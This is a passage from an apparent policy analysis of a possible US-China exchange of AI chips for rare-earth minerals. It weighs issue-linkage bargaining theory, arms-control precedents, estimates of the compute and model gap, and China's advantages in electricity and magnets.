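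| Talent | Stock of people, changed by training and migration | No, and people can teach others | Visas yes, knowledge no | Nobody | Whole economy | No, a government can only let people move |

In a swap of chips for minerals, Washington would deliver most of its side early, because chips keep working for years after delivery while minerals must be supplied continually. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. By that reasoning, Washington should rent out compute month by month in return for monthly mineral licences.

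China gives up every tonne of dysprosium it ships, but an American company that gave China a model's weights would still have the model. The company would lose sales, and the United States would lose the advantage of having something China lacked, but American users would have as capable a model as before. People could therefore see the same concession as giving up almost nothing or as ruinous, depending on how much they mind China having the model too.

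A country can also offer the use of a model without handing over a copy. In the spring of 2026, China Books Review's *Before parity* suggested giving selected Chinese firms controlled access to Mythos in return for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would use the model to look for security holes in the firms' software, up to a fixed number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). Washington could count the tokens and end the access at any point. It would have more trouble measuring China's restraint, and the Chinese firms would keep their repaired software.

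Private firms own most of what the US government would offer in a bargain. Favaro and Williams (2021) warned the British parliament that private development of new technologies could leave governments with less control over them. Washington still has considerable power to stop a company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company temporarily withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. But an export licence permits a sale without requiring it, so the chips Washington has promised may never arrive if Nvidia can earn more from American customers or if Chinese companies prefer Huawei.

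The value of each asset depends on the others. An extra chip is worth more to a country with spare electricity than to one that has chips it can't yet connect to the grid. This makes it impossible to give each asset a fixed price, but it also creates opportunities to trade.

### Barter without a common measure

People routinely trade unlike things without agreeing on what they are worth. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied this point to diplomacy. They saw most of the well-known attempts to link issues as efforts by strong countries to extend their bargaining power from one area into another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they argued that linking issues can also let countries complete more agreements that benefit both sides.

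Sebenius (1983) argues in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue to a negotiation can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Washington will not license chips for nothing if it would lose by doing so, and the same holds for Beijing and minerals, but exchanging the two licences may benefit both. Sebenius notes that negotiators weigh different issues against each other whenever they prefer one package to another, and that they need not value them in money. Analysts have used formal versions of this method in talks over the Panama Canal and American bases in the Philippines.

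Suppose one unit of AI computing requires one unit of chips and one unit of power equipment. The United States has 10 units of chips but only 8 units of power equipment. China has 12 units of power equipment but only 2 units of chips. They exchange American chips for Chinese power equipment, one unit for one unit.

| | US chips | US power | US computing | Chinese chips | Chinese power | Chinese computing |
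|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| After swapping one unit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| After swapping two units | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The first unit traded lets each country run one more unit of computing. The trade only requires Washington to prefer power equipment to idle chips and Beijing to prefer chips to power equipment it doesn't need, so nobody has to work out how many chips an electrical transformer is worth.

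Trading a second unit undoes the American gain, because it leaves the United States with spare power and too few chips. The United States then runs no more computing than it did before the trade, while China runs twice as much. A price that suited both countries for the first unit therefore no longer suits the United States for the second. An agreement would need to set quantities as well as prices, and to revise both when either country built more power stations or made more of its own chips.

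Linking issues can also prevent a deal. Sebenius warns that adding an issue can eliminate terms both sides would have accepted, and that complexity and missing information can spoil a deal that seems good in theory. For instance, if Beijing made the swap above depend on an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, Washington would probably go without the power equipment.

*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) uses game theory to study what happens when countries link an ordinary economic agreement to one on a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. The link may persuade more countries to contribute to the public good, but it may also reduce the number that cooperate on the economic issue. AI safety is partly such a public good, so if Washington made the mineral trade conditional on safety promises, it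 might get better promises but fewer minerals.

### When position is what matters

Tollison and Willett's argument is about absolute gains, or whether each country ends up with more than it had. A government that cares about relative gains asks whether it has improved its position compared with its rival. Dodge and Hochberg think concern for relative gains dominates. In their view, states will undermine any agreement that keeps them from improving their relative standing, and China will join one only if it expects an advantage.

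The first swap in the example leaves the American lead at 6 units of computing, so a government that cared only about the size of the lead would gain nothing. The ratio of American to Chinese computing falls from 4:1 to 3:1, so a government that cared only about the ratio would see an American loss and a Chinese gain. Different terms could reverse who gains, but they could not benefit both if the two rivals measure their positions in the same way, because any change that improves one's position worsens the other's.

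Governments probably care about both kinds of gain. Suppose each values a deal at its own gain minus a fraction *k* of the other's. If *a* is the American gain and *b* the Chinese gain, Washington accepts when *a* is greater than *kb*, and Beijing accepts when *b* is greater than *ka*. Both accept only if the ratio of *a* to *b* lies between *k* and 1/*k*.

- When *k* is 0, both accept any trade from which both gain.
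- When *k* is 0.5, they accept only if neither gains twice as much as the other or more.
- When *k* is 0.9, neither can gain more than about 11% above the other.
- When *k* is 1, they accept nothing.

The first swap in the example gives each country a gain of one unit, so it passes whenever *k* is below 1. If Washington instead got only half a unit of power for its unit of chips, it would gain half a unit of computing and China would gain one unit. Washington would refuse that swap if its *k* were 0.5 or higher, even though the swap would increase its computing.

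This calculation requires Washington to measure its own gain and China's on one scale, which barter avoided. In the example that scale is computing, but in a trade of chips for magnets, Washington would have to judge how much cars, missiles and AI models each contribute to national power.

How much a government should worry about its rival's gains depends on what the rival could do with them. James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that even advanced AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A country with a huge economic and military lead from AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, falling somewhat behind is less dangerous than it sounds, and both governments can safely keep *k* low. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A president who expected AI to make either China's or America's nuclear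 weapons useless would act as if *k* were close to 1.

The exchange of chip-design software for magnets in July 2025 shows that relative position doesn't always determine whether the two governments make a deal. But each government also wanted to escape the harm the other was already causing, so the exchange is weak evidence of what either would have given up without that pressure.

Two governments can also both believe they have gained from a deal if they measure their positions differently. Washington might measure the compute available for training frontier models, while Beijing measures how well its economy could survive an American embargo. SALT I benefited from such a disagreement, since the two delegations never agreed on what offset what. But a deal like this is vulnerable if either government changes its measure, because a new US administration that looked at total compute instead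 could decide that its predecessor had lost, even if China had kept every promise.

### How negotiators have paired unlike weapons

Arms control has some experience with trades between different kinds of weapons. Heather Williams, who now directs the nuclear weapons project at the think tank CSIS, worked on the idea at King's College London. *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (Williams, 2019) considered scenarios for limiting hypersonic glide vehicles, which can manoeuvre in flight at more than five times the speed of sound. King's College London's *Arms Control and Emerging Technology* describes a project that looked for similar opportunities across nuclear, conventional, cyber and space weapons.

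The approach is to decide what an agreement should achieve before settling the numbers. King's College London's *Arms Control* names two aims: crisis stability, in which neither side has a reason to strike first, and arms race stability, in which neither has a reason to keep building. It concludes that agreements on new technology are possible if they span different domains and allow for differences in what each side has. Negotiators can compare assets as different as a missile and an interceptor by asking how each affects the other side's confidence that it could retaliate.

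The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited interceptors, which reduced the number of missiles each side needed to be sure of getting through the other's defences. That made limits on missiles easier to accept. New START, signed in 2010, set an explicit exchange rate by counting each heavy bomber as one warhead. Both governments could use this figure even though a bomber could carry many warheads.

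Some analysts would now go further with missile defence. An article in War on the Rocks urges Washington to stop treating it as non-negotiable and to explore deals with unequal terms. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* suggests testing China's willingness to negotiate by offering talks on trade-offs that involve interceptors. But the report also describes new military technologies as very hard to balance.

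According to CSIS's *Arms Control after Ukraine*, the United States has little to spare in its nuclear arsenal if it wants to deter both Russia and China, so it is hard to see what it could give up in return for limits on theirs. Washington might therefore want to look beyond nuclear weapons, and access to chips would give it more to offer. BASIC's *Mapping the Influence* (2024) predicts that future agreements between the major powers will be asymmetric and cut across types of weapon, but adds that workable agreements are hard to identify because so many countries, interests and technologies are involved.

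Missiles, bombers and interceptors were at least all built to deliver nuclear weapons or to stop their delivery. Chips and magnets have no such common purpose. A magnet may go into a missile but more often goes into a car, and a chip may help design a weapon or answer homework questions. Nuclear forces could be compared by whether each side could still retaliate after a first strike, but chips and magnets have no equivalent standard.

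Governments created part of that simplicity, even for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe point out that long-range missiles and space rockets used much the same launch sites in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading governments and companies to draw a similar line in AI by giving military systems special hardware or digital watermarks. If that worked, negotiators could compare the two sides' military AI and leave the rest to ordinary trade. But governments would first have to accept the markings, and an army that gains from secrecy has little reason to accept them.

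Some agreements don't require countries to compare the value of different assets. Peczeli (2024) proposes constraining the most destabilising uses of new technologies without trying to stop militaries from adopting them more widely. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Towards more competitive long term arms control* offers four proposals that don't require equal numbers, such as a ban on aiming nuclear weapons at cities. In the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, both presidents made the same promise, so nobody had to weigh one country's concession against a different one. That approach works for restraint in how countries use AI, but it doesn't provide the magnets Washington wants or the chips Beijing wants.

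### Signs of a workable exchange rate

The two governments could trade these assets at some rate without agreeing on a theory of national power. The best evidence that both found the rate tolerable would be repeated trades on similar terms. For example, Washington might regularly license a set amount of compute for a set tonnage of rare earths, with neither side demanding new terms after each summit. A single swap during a crisis would be much weaker evidence, because a government may accept bad terms to end an embargo.

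The rate of exchange between chips and minerals should also change for reasons that both sides can recognise. As Huawei's chips improve, Beijing should offer fewer minerals for an H200, and as American companies find other suppliers of magnets, Washington should offer fewer chips for Chinese ones. If the rate instead jumped with each quarrel over Taiwan, the two governments would be trading political favours in the form of chips and magnets.

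How the two governments behaved in a dispute would also help show whether they believed in the exchange rate. Suppose Beijing held back a tenth of the minerals it had promised. If Washington believed in the rate, it would hold back about a tenth of the chips. If Washington stopped all chips instead, or Beijing then stopped all minerals, the rate would have had little influence on either government.

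Researchers could estimate an exchange rate before any trade took place. Favaro and Williams describe a survey in which 61 experts scored new military technologies on measures including how much each could help with a disarming first strike or spread disinformation in a crisis. Researchers could similarly ask American and Chinese officials, separately and in confidence, how many months of rare-earth licences they would exchange for a given amount of compute. If the Americans would accept six months and the Chinese would offer up to nine, a deal would be possible. The experts in the survey had an easier task, because they could judge each technology by its effect on a crisis. American officials might disagree among themselves about how much chips are worth as much as they disagreed with the Chinese, since the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the carmakers want different things from a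 trade.

So far, Beijing has turned away H200 chips that it could have bought with money. It either places very little value on them or expects a better offer. Setting a price for the chips in minerals would mean little until Chinese customs lets some in.

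## How large the American lead in chips and models is

How much Beijing would give up for American chips depends on how many chips it already has and how good its own are. Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about fivefold to more than 25-fold, mainly because some cover all the chips in use and others cover one year's production.

### Installed chips and new chips

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they divide the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do, then multiply by the number of chips. This measure leaves out memory and software. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s even though the H20 is arguably better for inference.

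Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American companies also own data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

The gap in new chips is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the totals come to 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By that measure, Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range. Google adds to the American total with its own chips, called TPUs. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those equal 2 million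 H100s, more than twice what Huawei is expected to produce all year. China's share of installed compute is larger than its share of production because it has acquired many American chips.

McGuire's figure of 2% for 2026 compares all of China with all American firms. He gives no working for it, but *China's AI Chip Deficit* shows how he built an earlier estimate for Huawei and Nvidia. He multiplied the number of chips of each type that each company would make by that type's performance, then compared the totals. For 2026 he assumed that Huawei would make one million chips, half of them the older Ascend 910C and half the newer Ascend 950, and that Nvidia would make 6.75 million. Huawei's total came to less than 3% of Nvidia's. Doubling Huawei's production raised the figure to about 4%, which is close to Epoch's later estimate.

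A rough calculation extends Epoch's estimate to all American and Chinese firms. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so American firms together probably produce about 37 million H100-equivalents this year. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute in Chinese-made chips, which suggests about 1.1 million for all Chinese firms. That is about 3% of the American total, so McGuire's figure is somewhat low but of the right order of magnitude.

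### Slower chips and scarce memory

Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit calculations per second, while Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion. At 8 bits, the Ascend is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At the prices Epoch assumes, about $20,000 for the Ascend and $40,000 for the B300, Nvidia's customers get 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but no more memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can produce a model's answers, so Chinese companies lose less from using Huawei chips for inference than for training.

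Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei plans a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

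China has trouble making both the processors and their memory. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

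Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory even scarcer. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind. The rest depend on foreign memory, much of it from a stockpile of more than 10 million units that Chinese firms built before the American controls of December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

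*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) instead names the manufacture of advanced processors as China's main bottleneck. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's processors by the end of 2025. Whether processors or memory is the bottleneck affects what Washington could offer. If Huawei has more processors than it has memory for, a licence to sell memory could be worth more to Beijing than a small shipment of finished chips, but it would also help Huawei much more.

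### What Chinese companies can use

Chinese companies can use more compute than there is in China, because they also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count the compute they use in both places.

| Source of compute | Best estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
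| Foreign chips diverted despite the controls | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese-made chips provide less than a third of the total, so annual production is a poor guide to what Chinese companies have today. The legal purchases include stocks of H800s and similar chips from before the October 2023 rules. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

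The figures for diverted and rented chips are very uncertain. Epoch's best estimate for diverted chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A partial check comes from a Chinese government speech, pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside the country. It equals only about 800,000 if it counts 8-bit calculations.

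ChinaTalk compares its total with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. By that comparison, Chinese companies would have access to about 14% of the world's AI compute, and the American lead would be closer to 5 to 1 than 7 to 1. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad could widen the lead again by making chips harder to rent. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But those delays would matter little if a whole run took place in one data centre.

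Training the largest models requires many chips in one place, and here China is further behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Three measures of the gap between models

The lag in months is the time since an American model first matched the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on it in December 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, so DeepSeek was eight months behind. Given the margin of error, the score could be anywhere from 141 to 147, and the lag anywhere from seven months to almost a year. Epoch AI calculates that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end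 of 2025, ranging from four to 14.

In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The newest Chinese example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model (one whose developer keeps the weights private), according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

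The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The gap had looked smaller in the summer. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models while costing 40% less, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated as a sign that the lead might have collapsed.

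The third measure is the share of real tasks a model can complete. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the best recent models at hacking tasks, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. The gap may be smaller in ordinary office work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

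### Why the measures disagree

The American lead can look different in months than in points because AI does not improve at a steady pace. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. It also found that the leading models had been gaining 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, but the lag was only four because the leaders had recently improved faster than usual. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points grows the same day, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model to match it.

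The size of the lead also depends on which tests are used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of tests to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects what was difficult when it was written. Once most models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better.

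Small differences on short tests can also become large ones in real work. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 98%. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model completes 37% of such tasks and the second only 13%. The models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but the first would complete nearly three times as many of these tasks.

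All three measures usually compare models that the public can use, so they miss any that a company holds back. For a pact on dangerous models, the hacking tests are more relevant than the 93-day figure, because a model can catch up in general ability and still be much less useful to an attacker.

### Chips, money and method

McGuire attributes the American lead to compute alone. Chan also points to money. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Because the Chinese companies charge less and give many models away, the revenue gap exaggerates the gap in quality, but it still limits what they can spend on chips and staff.

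Chinese companies partly make up for this with efficient methods. Many of their models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and store the parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in the summer of 2025, each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Qwen3 scored 145 on the index, and gpt-oss-120b scored 140. The margins of error overlap slightly, and OpenAI may keep its best methods for its closed models, but the result gives no sign that Chinese developers make worse use of the same compute.

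More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is about 120 times the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, but Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher. These compute figures cover only the final training run, so they leave out experiments and whatever a Chinese developer gained through distillation.

Chips are probably the largest part of the American lead, but other factors also affect the lag. In Gan's model, seven times as much research compute makes research about 2.6 times as fast. With that difference in speed, Chinese companies would have fallen further behind every year if they couldn't copy American work, but the lag has not grown steadily. Epoch AI also notes that leading AI developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so the national totals may exaggerate the gap in research compute between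 American and Chinese developers.

The rule on data centres abroad could help separate these causes. ByteDance has relied heavily on rented chips in South-East Asia. If its models fell behind those of Chinese companies that rent less, while its staff and spending stayed the same, that would be good evidence that chips matter most. Rental prices could help show whether Chinese companies are short of chips or money. If they had the money but couldn't get the chips, renting an H100 would cost much more in China than in the United States.

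Separating the effect of chips from the effects of staff and method would require more comparisons of models developed with equal compute, including the compute used for experiments. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If that model performed as well as one trained with the same compute on Nvidia hardware, China's problem would be the number of chips it can make. If it performed much worse, the chips' quality and software would matter too, as DeepSeek's failed attempt with R2 suggests.

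## How far power, factories, minerals, data and talent make up for fewer chips

China has fewer and slower AI chips than the United States, but it has more of several other things that AI needs. How much these help depends on whether they substitute for chips or complement them. A substitute, such as a more efficient training method, lets a developer get the same result with fewer chips. A complement makes chips more useful but can't replace them. A country that leads in a complement may still gain little from it if it has too few chips, but the lead may give it leverage over a rival that has plenty of chips and lacks the complement.

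### Electricity

China used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, notes that the country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. At the end of October 2026 it had 4,160 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The gap between China and the United States is even larger in new construction.

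| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | About 550 GW | 53 GW, including 15 GW of batteries |
| Solar and wind within that | More than 430 GW | About 33 GW at most |
| Latest figures | About 410 GW more in October 2026 than a year before | 86 GW planned for 2026, including 24 GW of batteries and 6.3 GW of gas |

The American figures come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The Chinese total for 2025 comes from Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*, a translated industry report, and the solar and wind figure comes from China's State Council.

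These totals measure what power stations could produce at full output, which solar and wind farms seldom reach. In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese plants produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is about a third of the time, and 214 hours less than in the same months of 2025. Output from the larger generating companies grew by only 1.8%. The drop in hours is partly due to the amount of solar added, but it also suggests that China is building power stations faster than it needs them. Even without solar and wind, China added about 120 GW in 2025, more than twice what the United States added from all sources.

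Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times the expected needs of the world's data centres, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). The surplus is fairly new, because China's boom in building power capacity followed shortages in 2021 and 2022. Chinese data centres of all kinds had a capacity of 32 GW at the end of 2025. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues expect these data centres to use only about 2.3% of the country's electricity in 2030.

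Much of China's solar and wind power is in the west, far from the big coastal cities. China moves it over 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, and its lines between provinces can carry 370 GW in all, according to S&P Global. It also moves some computing west, closer to the power, through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (Brookings, *Interwoven frontiers*). After touring Chinese AI centres in 2025, Ma reported that people there regarded electricity as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

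### The American grid and ways around it

In the United States, the median power project takes more than five years to go from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, according to the American Public Power Association. The wait may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years for projects completed in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

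American demand for electricity is growing faster than dependable supply. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that American companies will add 21 GW of data centres in 2026, while new power plants will add barely 15 GW a year that grid operators can count on when demand peaks. Other customers need some of that too. Most of the 86 GW of new capacity planned for 2026 is solar and batteries. New solar farms add little in the evening, when all solar farms stop producing, and four-hour batteries run out in longer shortages. By this estimate, the country's spare capacity runs out in 2027.

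Robb (2026), who heads the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, told Congress that 13 of its 23 regions could run short of supply within ten years. A Goldman analyst expects almost every American grid to lack adequate spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). But FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, found in May that new capacity had improved the outlook for the summer.

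CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* agrees that power is the main bottleneck, but attributes it to the difficulty of connecting new data centres to the grid rather than a shortage of energy. If so, companies can avoid a slow connection by generating their own power.

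Many developers already generate their own power on site. The company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt (MW) data centre into operation in 122 days. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites this as a reason to think supply will keep up with demand. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. The largest gas turbines take three or four years to arrive, but developers have turned to smaller engines and fuel cells, and the shortage has proved easier to get around than many had feared. Some companies also now accept less than near-perfect reliability, and many of the data centres Meta builds for AI have no backup generators.

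Data centres could also get around the problem by using less power when the grid is most strained. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for about 22 hours, the existing grid could free up 76 GW for them, according to Ostrovsky. That is close to what American AI might need in 2030. But operators would have to make the cuts exactly when the grid was short, and they dislike stopping such expensive chips.

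These workarounds have drawbacks. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Local opposition could slow the approval of such projects. The US can therefore solve much of its power problem with money, but more slowly and less completely than the 122-day example suggests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. A company in that position would benefit more from extra power than from extra chips.

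### Matching 72,000 Nvidia chips

China has the opposite problem. Suppose an American company runs 1,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200, each with 72 chips, and a Chinese company wants to match their 16-bit computing power with Huawei systems. The figures for Nvidia and Huawei's CloudMatrix come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Those for the newer Atlas 950, which uses Ascend 950 chips, come from Huawei.

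| | Nvidia GB200 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei Atlas 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of one system, in quadrillions of calculations per second | 180 | 300 | 31 |
| Power for one system | 145 kW | 559 kW | About 100 kW |
| Systems needed | 1,000 | 600 | About 5,800 |
| AI chips needed | 72,000 | 230,400 | About 370,000 |
| Total power | 145 MW | 335 MW | About 580 MW |
| Electricity per year | 1.3 billion kWh | 2.9 billion kWh | 5.1 billion kWh |
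| Electricity cost per year | $102 million | $165 million | $284 million |

The costs are calculated as if every system ran at full power all year. The Chinese price is $56 per megawatt-hour, which Tom's Hardware gives for some regions in 2025, and the American price of $80 is an assumption. The table leaves out cooling for the building, and the Atlas figure covers only the cabinets that hold the chips. The comparison also treats software as using both companies' chips equally well, which makes Huawei's systems look better than they are.

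The newer Huawei system does worse here because its designers favoured less precise calculations. Both it and Nvidia's system are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the comparison hardly changes. Huawei's power disadvantage is smaller in inference, where memory matters more. The CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's system for the same 16-bit computing speed, but only 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth.

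Even with cheap Chinese electricity, the Atlas systems cost more to power than Nvidia's, and they would until the price fell to about $20 per megawatt-hour. But the extra $182 million a year is small next to the price of the hardware. At $20,000 each, 370,000 Ascends would cost $7.4 billion, while 72,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each would cost $2.9 billion. A company that can afford the Ascends can easily pay the extra electricity bill, and China's plentiful power makes these inefficient chips worth running.

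It can't supply the chips themselves. These 370,000 Ascends would be about a quarter of all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and they would match 72,000 of Nvidia's expected 5.9 million. To match Nvidia's whole output at that ratio, Huawei would need about 30 million Ascends, 20 times its expected 2026 output. China could power that many, since they would draw roughly 47 GW, less than an eighth of the spare capacity Goldman expects it to have in 2030.

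The calculation also supports Ostrovsky's argument about American companies. If electricity were twice as expensive, the owner of the Nvidia racks would pay another $102 million a year to run chips worth $2.9 billion. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of computing brings a leading AI company tens of billions of dollars a year, so a few months' delay would cost it more than years of expensive power.

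Nvidia's efficiency advantage is also growing. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as much inference per watt from Vera Rubin, the GB200's successor, which it planned to ship in the second half of 2026. One Vera Rubin rack can do about as many 8-bit calculations as 1,200 Ascend 950s, judging by figures from Tom's Hardware.

### Minerals and factories

China's position is stronger in minerals than in electricity because other countries depend on its minerals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that in 2024 China did 91% of the world's refining of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the strongest type of permanent magnet. More rare earths would not help a Chinese developer who is short of chips, so the minerals matter for AI mainly because Beijing can withhold them from other countries.

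A magnet shortage would affect American data centres mostly indirectly. They use magnets in hard drives, fans and pumps, but car factories and weapons makers need far more, so a shortage would hurt the United States a great deal without slowing its AI companies much. Yttrium, a rare earth that needs a Chinese export licence, may be more important. Manufacturers use it in the coatings that protect gas turbine blades from heat. If Beijing withheld it for long, American companies would have more trouble generating their own power.

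| Product | China's position | Use in American data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | 91% of world refining for magnets (2024) | Turbine coatings, chipmaking tools |
| Permanent magnets | 94% of production (2024) | Hard drives, fans and pumps |
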